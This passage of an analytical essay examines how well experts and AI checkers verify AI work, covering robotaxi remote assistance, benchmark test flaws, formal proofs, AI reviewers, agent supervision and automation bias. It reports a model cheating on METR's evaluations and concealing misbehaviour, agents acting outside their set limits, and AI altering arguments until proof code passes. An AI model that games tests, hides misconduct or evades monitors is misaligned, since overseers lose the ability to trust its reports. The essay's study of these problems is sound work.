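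Waymo has also published only one figure for assistants on duty. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026) reports more than half a million paid rides a week by September, around a quarter more than in February, but there is no count of assistants for that month. The number of assistants has quite likely risen, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) assumes that the expansion will require more remote staff. However, the growth in total oversight is inferred from the plans for the fleet, and a large enough fall in requests for assistance would reverse it.

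### When every car asks at once

An average of two minutes per ride is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs, because requests do not arrive evenly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that by about 5 pm requests were far above the usual volume and answers were slow. Some cars stopped at intersections to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service just before 6 pm.

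Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary traffic can also hold up a car for two minutes. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, refers to reports that about 1,500 vehicles stalled. That is more vehicles than Waymo says it had in the area, so the figure may be a count of stops.

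Sending people only the exceptions saves time as long as the exceptions are independent of one another. A fallen tree affects only a few driverless cars, but in a blackout all of them need help with the same problem within minutes, and a company staffed for normal days runs out of assistants. If it staffs for blackouts instead, most of its assistants will have little to do on most days.

Waymo has set up an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. Like Lopopolo's rule about network requests, marking a region lets a person deal once with a problem that would otherwise keep coming back. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are overloaded, will take robotaxis out of service, bring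 in more assistants or move requests to another centre.

### Ratios that legislators considered

A law could force the number of assistants to grow with the fleet even if the software improves. An early version of a California bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, required at least one remote worker for every three driverless passenger vehicles. A later California Legislature analysis gives a ratio of one for every five. For comparison, if these rules had applied to Waymo's whole fleet in February, the first would have required 1,000 people on duty and the second 600, while Waymo had 70. China long required about one assistant for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

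By June 2026, the bill had dropped its fixed ratio and instead required companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) records that the bill became law on 30 September. Under a fixed ratio, a company that halved the number of requests from its cars would still need as many assistants. Under a duty to respond immediately, it could employ fewer, but it would have to plan for evenings like the one in San Francisco.

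More assistants would not guarantee better decisions. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car was supposed to reject unsafe advice but did not.

The assistants' expertise also varies. Waymo reserves collisions and other complex incidents for a team of its most experienced assistants, all based in the United States. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence, a clean record and good English. The driverless-truck company Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who held commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. These assistants are experts in the loose sense that they know how to drive, but that requirement will not make them as scarce as radiologists, because most adults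 could meet it.

### Why the fields went different ways

Whether firms keep expert oversight depends heavily on who a mistake harms. A missed cancer harms an identifiable patient who can sue, which is one reason for a hospital to keep a radiologist reading every mammogram. When a robotaxi gets stuck at a junction, its operator loses fares and goodwill the same evening. The harm from a video that stays online is spread across viewers who may never complain to TikTok. Catalini and colleagues expected firms to drop expert review where harm is spread across many people. The moderation cuts fit that expectation, though falling costs alone could explain them.

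The speed of feedback affects how quickly a company can learn to do without people. Waymo knew within an hour that its assistants were overwhelmed, and could test a remedy in the next power cut. The Swedish researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. With feedback that slow, a hospital may keep a second reader for years after she stops being useful, because nobody has shown that it can manage without her. Some errors also produce less feedback than others. People whose videos TikTok wrongly removes find out at once, but nobody has a list of the harmful videos that the software missed. Similarly, a fluent mistranslation looks fine to a client who can't read the original.

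Whether saving time on each item reduces total hours depends on how much volume grows in response, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If reading time per mammogram falls by 44%, as the number of readings suggests, the number of mammograms would have to rise by 79% to restore the old total. That won't happen in a programme that invites women of certain ages at set intervals. Moderation is similar, because people do not post more videos when it gets cheaper for TikTok to check them. In both cases, the hours spent on checking should fall unless volume grows for some other reason. Doctors can always order more scans of other kinds, however, and robotaxis can keep taking passengers from human drivers for a long time. Demand for translation may be just as elastic, but much of the new demand is for text that was not worth translating before, and few clients will pay a person to correct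 the translation.

Licences determine whether an employer can respond to a shortage by hiring somebody cheaper. Only a doctor with years of specialist training can work as a radiologist, so the number of training posts limits supply and supports pay. The law also requires a clinician's involvement in some medical work. By contrast, TikTok can give a moderator's work to a contractor, and many translation clients can hire anyone they like, although courts often insist on a certified translator. A licence preserves the job whether or not the person doing it still improves the result, so high employment among radiologists doesn't by itself show that their checking works.

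These factors matter more in combination than individually. Four of them favour radiologists, since errors are serious, feedback is slow, demand is growing and the work requires a licence. Moderators have almost none of these advantages. Remote assistants for driverless cars fall in between, because demand is growing fast but each car apparently needs less help than before.

The table gives the figures for each field. An empty cell marks a question that the evidence above does not answer with a number.

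| | Radiology | Translation | Content moderation (TikTok) | Driverless cars (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volume** | | | | Over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026; over 500,000 in September |
| **Share a human examines** | 100% of mammograms in MASAI, by one reader or two | | | |
| **Human time per item** | Reading workload down 44% in MASAI | | | Under 2 minutes of paid assistant time per ride |
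| **Jobs** | US employment projected to grow 5%, 2024–34 | | Several hundred UK jobs at risk and up to 150 cut in Berlin, 2025 | About 70 assistants on duty, February 2026 |
| **Pay** | US average $571,000 in 2025 | | | |

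## How far AI systems can check other AI systems

Waymo's cars save their assistants time by handling most situations themselves, and the Swedish screening software saved radiologists time by deciding which mammograms needed a second reader. AI could save experts far more time if it could also check finished work. A machine can do this in three main ways. An executable test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. A formal proof sets out an argument in steps so small that a simple program can confirm each one. An AI reviewer reads the work and gives an opinion. People still have to decide what the correct test result is, whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and how far to trust an AI reviewer's opinion.

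### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, the benchmark that Monperrus cites as evidence of what coding agents can do, relies on executable tests. The agent gets a description of each bug it has to fix but does not see the tests.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench for flaws. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI used their reviews to select a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. A year and a half later, the company reexamined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

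Most of the flawed tests depended on something the agent could not have known. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% found to be flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the full set. An agent that fixed every fault correctly and failed only on those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models also passed problems they should have found nearly impossible, because they had seen the answers in training. It therefore took engineers who understood the code to tell whether a failure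 was due to a bad test or a pass was due to memorized answers.

The same difficulty arises when an agent passes a test in a way that the test's designers had ruled out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

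| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Evaluators can get very different success rates from the same runs, depending on how they count cheating. Suppose a model passes six of ten long tasks but cheats on three of those six. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (three out of seven) if the evaluators discard those three attempts. They can't choose between these figures from the test results alone. They must first recognise the cheating, then consider what the test was meant to measure. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term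 trend to judge that the model it tested was not far ahead of its rivals.

Experts spent a lot of time checking SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each problem in 2024 and at least six reviewed each audited problem, for a total of more than 5,900 individual reviews. The advantage of an automated check is that this work is spread over every model tested since, so it amounts to very little per answer. But after only about 18 months, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

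The best models passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole set. Some of the tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. For a firm that wants to stop reviewing code, lenient tests are more dangerous than tests that reject good work, because a rejection gives somebody a reason to look at the code.

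### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof gives much stronger assurance than testing because it covers every case, not only those somebody thought to try. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which they can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof against basic rules of logic.

Mathematicians turned to such tools partly because human reviewers could not fully check some proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees worked on it for years but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

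AI has made the shortage of referees much worse. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three a day later, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

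It is unclear whether people or machines found the error, because the reports conflict. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and mathematicians have to read the others before anyone can rely on them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified. OpenAI had published attempts at ten research-level problems in February,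 and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes such proofs as hard to verify without expert review.

Even a successful Lean check leaves work for an expert. According to Lee (2026) in *(auto)formalization, but why*, verification establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used, but not that this statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

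A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse, because the proof still succeeds. If the Lean version applied only when *n* was a multiple of 4, a valid proof would establish something mathematicians have known since the seventeenth century. The kernel would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only that it had passed would think it covered the whole theorem.

OpenAI's release shows that such gaps are common enough to matter. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that has been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

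Comparing a statement with its formal version is usually easy for someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics, but it gets harder when the statement relies on concepts that Lean's trusted library does not yet contain. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that fix the theorem's meaning. An expert can ignore the other 98% or so but has to read those 5,600 lines very carefully. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

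A formal proof can also be correct while the written proof published with it remains unverified. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. An AI that has to produce valid Lean code can change the argument until the code passes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, while OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but a mathematician who builds on a step in the written paper cannot rely on the Lean check to verify that step.

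Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often an AI mistranslates an ordinary paper, and human translators have to deal with the same ambiguities.

Formal proof already replaces some expert review in mathematics. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the field's best-known open problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean, more code than anyone can read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. But formal proof works only for claims that people can state exactly. It can't establish whether a bank's letter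 to a customer is fair or a hospital's discharge summary is complete, because those standards can't be written in Lean.

### How accurate are AI reviewers?

AI reviewers matter most for work of that kind, because they can comment on an output even if nobody has written a test or a formal statement for it. People usually judge these reviewers by how often they agree with experts, which can be very misleading when most of the work is fine. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders each assess 100 items. Here I label the graders an expert and an AI reviewer, and assume the expert is right.

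| | Expert passes it | Expert finds it faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reviewer passes it** | 85 | 5 |
| **AI reviewer finds it faulty** | 5 | 5 |

The two agree on 90 items out of 100. But the AI reviewer misses five of the ten faulty items, and it also raises five false alarms, so half of its warnings are wrong. Much of the agreement is what chance would produce. Two graders who each pass 90% of items at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only agreement beyond chance:

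**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, the graders' chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. High raw agreement doesn't show that graders catch errors, since two graders who passed everything would agree 100% of the time.

Measuring the miss rate properly takes expert time, especially when faults are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a random sample of 100 contains about two faults, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by about 50 percentage points. To collect 40 faults, experts would have to examine about 2,000 outputs. They could examine fewer by oversampling outputs that are likely to be faulty, but they would have to correct for the oversampling and would still need another way to look for faults that nobody suspected.

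OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is one of the few direct comparisons between AI reviewers and experts on the same difficult job. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. If the engineers were right, the agents and researcher missed at least 49 broken tasks, about a fifth of the total.

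The engineers and the agents mostly agreed about what was wrong, with their labels overlapping in 74% of cases. They differed most on lenient tests. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. To spot a lenient test, a reviewer has to notice what is missing, such as a requirement that no test covers. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have been weakest on the fault that a firm most needs to catch before it drops human review, though one benchmark is limited evidence. The comparison also leaves out any broken tasks that the first filter missed, since neither side looked at them. The agents also had a researcher's help, so the results may overstate how well they would do alone.

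Evidence from everyday code review is less favourable to AI but harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined comments on pull requests in open-source projects with AI-generated code. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The paper also examined 98 pull requests that authors or maintainers had abandoned after purely automated review. In 60% of these, fewer than about a third of the comments concerned anything important, such as a crash or a security hole.

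Chowdhury and Ferdous's data don't really support their conclusion that AI should support human reviewers and not replace them. Maintainers may have ignored a pull request because they did not want it, which would explain both the lack of human comments and the failure to merge. A lower merge rate might even be a good sign, if the reviewers had found real faults. Chowdhury and Ferdous measured the noise in comments only for abandoned pull requests, so readers can't tell whether merged ones attracted better comments. More than a third of the abandoned ones involved GitHub's security-scanning bot, a narrower tool than a general AI reviewer. Above all, the study didn't count the defects that either kind of reviewer missed.

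An agent's confidence in its own work can't replace a reviewer's check. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted an answer in every one of its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

A firm might respond to imperfect AI reviewers by using several. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faulty outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same ones, the pair still misses 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m*, the general formula is:

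**share missed by both = m² + correlation × m × (1 − m)**

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they coincide completely. The table applies the formula to 10,000 faulty outputs.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Faulty outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 325 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.25 between two reviewers' misses more than triples the number of faults that get past both, compared with independent reviewers. This supports part of Catalini and colleagues' objection that AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check. But at a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches nearly half of the faults that the first one missed, and it may cost very little, so calling such checking a false economy goes too far. The danger is that a firm will multiply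 the two miss rates, conclude that only 1% of faults get through, and cut its human review accordingly.

There are good reasons to expect an AI checker to make some of the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that AI reviewers often examine code written by an AI from the same provider. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems. According to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model found the arguments, helped people write them up and translated them into Lean. If the model had misunderstood a problem, it could have carried the misunderstanding into the formal statement, and Lean's kernel would not have detected it.

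Programmers have written separate versions of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, in several languages. The versions probably don't share bugs, so an error in checking a proof is very unlikely. But they don't protect against a badly translated theorem, because they all start from the same statement.

Human reviewers can have correlated misses too. The roughly 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified had all passed review by three engineers working independently. In 2024 those engineers can have rejected at most 1,199 of the 1,699 problems for flaws, so at least 6.4% of the flawed problems passed (82 out of 1,281). If one engineer's objection was enough to exclude a problem and their misses were independent, each engineer must have missed at least 40% of the flaws, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 6.4%. More likely, the engineers tended to overlook the same things. A test that requires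 a function name the problem doesn't mention looks reasonable to someone who has just read the official solution. The flaws became easier to see once capable models had produced correct solutions that failed the tests, though the later auditors may also have applied a stricter standard.

This suggests choosing a second checker that works differently from the first. A test that runs the code, a person who knows the customer and an AI that reads every line are less likely to miss the same problems than three copies of the best available AI reviewer.

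### AI that helps an expert decide

AI can also help people check AI systems while leaving the final decision to them. In critique, a model points out possible faults and a person judges whether they are real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Both methods assume that people find it easier to recognise a fault that has been pointed out than to find it unaided.

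The SWE-bench Pro audit was a practical example of critique. The automated filter reduced 731 tasks to 286, so the engineers had about 60% fewer tasks to read. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. The engineers had to form their own opinion of each task before they saw the AI's analysis. This kept their judgements more independent of that analysis, although it must have taken longer than asking them to approve the AI's conclusions. The audit had no comparison group of engineers working without the AI's analysis, so it did not measure how much the analysis improved their decisions.

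*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues against training AI to predict the scores human referees give to scientific papers. Referees short of time judge partly by superficial signs of quality, so an AI that imitates their scores learns to rely on those signs too, and produces more scores without any more checking.

Their model has a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of papers that someone properly verifies, and let *r* be how much referees' superficial judgements vary through error, relative to how much the papers really differ in value. The correlation between a paper's score and its real value is then:

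**correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)**

If *r* is 1 and referees verify half the papers, the correlation is 0.89. If submissions multiply and referees can verify only a tenth, the correlation falls to 0.74. An AI that predicts scores does not raise it, but one that reruns experiments, or checks that a paper's code does what the paper describes, could bring the verified share back to half and the correlation to 0.89.

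The model assumes that a verified paper always gets the score it deserves, which overstates the accuracy of both referees and machines, and You and colleagues have not tested the model on real reviews. Still, the distinction is useful for employers. A lawyer can check an AI's warnings about a contract faster if each one comes with the relevant clause, but a rating of 8 out of 10 gives her nothing to verify.

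### Supervising thousands of agents

Checking an agent's actions while it works is harder than checking a finished document, because some actions can't be undone. A programmer can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch. A company can also let another AI system approve the actions and refer only doubtful ones to a person.

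Companies that run AI agents at large scale have little alternative to automated approval. Anthropic has reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, and states that people still supervise the work. That is possible, but not if people approve every step. If each agent took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to approve it, Anthropic would need 5,000 people on duty at all times. If an AI approver instead referred one action in a thousand to a person, who spent five minutes on it, 150 people would be enough.

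The remaining risk depends on what the approver misses. At the same invented rate, the agents take 43 million actions a day. If one in 100,000 is harmful and the approver misses 10% of those, about 43 harmful actions a day go ahead without a person seeing them. The company could make the approver more cautious, but the approver would then refer more harmless actions, and the company would need more people to review them. "Human supervision" can therefore describe arrangements that differ greatly in how many actions people review and how many harmful actions go ahead unseen.

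In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such failures, in which their agents had acted outside the limits set for them.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives an outside view of supervision at OpenAI. OpenAI monitors how its staff use its models, and it told METR about several incidents that this monitoring had revealed. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. However, METR's independence was limited because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published report. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

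METR also points out that if a future model misbehaved less often, it would be hard to tell whether its training had worked or it had learned to avoid detection. Outside evaluators could not find out from a test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. One way to investigate is to plant known violations among the agents' actions and count how many the monitor catches. This takes people who can invent violations that the monitor's designers did not anticipate, and who keep inventing new ones as the agents and the monitor change.

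## How well human experts catch AI errors

The people who back up an automated monitor also make mistakes, and researchers have measured these mistakes for years. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which is close to what a reviewer does.

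The results are in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23). People and AI together beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but when the AI was better, giving people the final say made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

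In one pair of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

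Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers that predate current language models, so the figures are dated, but newer experiments show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and read new experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 update covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI's own score, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models.

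### When review makes the output better

A combined score hides two things that a reviewer does: correcting wrong outputs and spoiling right ones. Suppose an AI system gets a fraction *e* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer corrects a fraction *d* of the wrong ones, which is the detection rate, and wrongly changes a fraction *f* of the right ones. If a missed error and a spoiled output do equal harm, review helps only when:

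**e × d > (1 − e) × f**

Rearranging this gives the error rate above which review is useful:

**threshold error rate = f ÷ (d + f)**

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 1% of correct outputs, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. The next table shows the results for 1,000 outputs at several error rates.

| AI error rate | Errors | Caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Net benefit, equal harms | Net benefit if a missed error is 10 times as harmful |
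|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 9.5 | +20.5 | +290.5 |
| 1.6% | 16 | 9.6 | 9.8 | about 0 | +86 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | about 10 | −7 | +20 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | about 10 | −9.4 | −4 |

At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer catches 30 errors and spoils 9.5 good outputs. At 0.5%, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, catches 3 errors and spoils about 10 good outputs. So when an AI system makes few enough errors, review can make its output worse.

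If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a needless change, the threshold becomes *f* ÷ (*k* × *d* + *f*), which falls to about 0.17% when *k* is 10. At an error rate of 0.5%, the benefits of review equal its harms when a missed error is about 3.3 times as harmful as a needless change. For a lawyer reviewing contracts, *k* may be very large, because rewording a good clause does little damage. But a doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one does as much harm as the errors she is there to catch, so *k* is close to 1. Whether review is justified therefore depends on how much harm the reviewer's own mistakes do, as well as on how high the stakes are.

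The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. The AI's error rate alone also doesn't show whether human review will help. The AI that judged birds and hotel reviews was wrong 27% of the time at both tasks. When people made the final decision, errors fell by 17 per 100 cases for birds and rose by 4 per 100 for hotel reviews. The difference came entirely from how well people chose which of the AI's answers to change.

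### Older experiments with doctors and recruiters

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without access to OpenAI's GPT-4. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, access to it barely improved the doctors' scores.

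Doctors can also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
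|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 account, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes automation bias to divided attention. People who have other things to attend to stop checking the machine independently. If so, we would expect people to check a more reliable system less. A 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, reported by Margondai and colleagues, supports this. Recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

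That result matters for the threshold, because the formula treats the detection rate as fixed. If better AI makes reviewers relax and their detection rate drops from 60% to 30%, the threshold rises from 1.6% to 3.2%. The AI's falling error rate would then reach the threshold sooner than if the detection rate had stayed at 60%.

Experiments like Dratsch's may overstate how often doctors are misled at work. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which electrocardiogram software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and presumably caught the error in the rest. One patient in ten still received unnecessary drugs.

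### Planted errors in a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct recent test of trained clinicians, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model.

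Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given some recommendations with planted errors. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the other half did no harm, wrong advice lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases it affected.

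The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from convincing errors. It can't show whether the training helped, since everyone took it, or whether partly wrong advice was worse than none, since there was no group without AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a language model made on its own. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After the doctors answered, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

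The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When CORA was wrong and the doctors had been right, those who saw no support for CORA's answer in the cited sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The citations were meant to help doctors check CORA's answers, but they made a wrong answer more persuasive when they seemed to support it.

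The published counts also show how the doctors performed as reviewers of CORA, although the researchers did not present the results this way.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CORA right** | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| **CORA wrong** | 31 | 61 | 92 |

CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so accepting all its answers would have beaten the doctors' final answers by about five points. The doctors avoided 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases CORA got right. Those rates put the threshold at about 24%, nearly twice CORA's error rate of 12.5%. Letting the doctors decide would have been worthwhile only if following a wrong AI answer did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

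These results don't show that dermatologists should defer to CORA. The questions came from exams, with no patient to see, and the model may have been trained on some of them. On open-ended questions about newer cases, a version of CORA built on a similar model got only 62% right. If doctors caught wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong at the same rates on those questions, their review would help, because the 38% error rate is well above the threshold.

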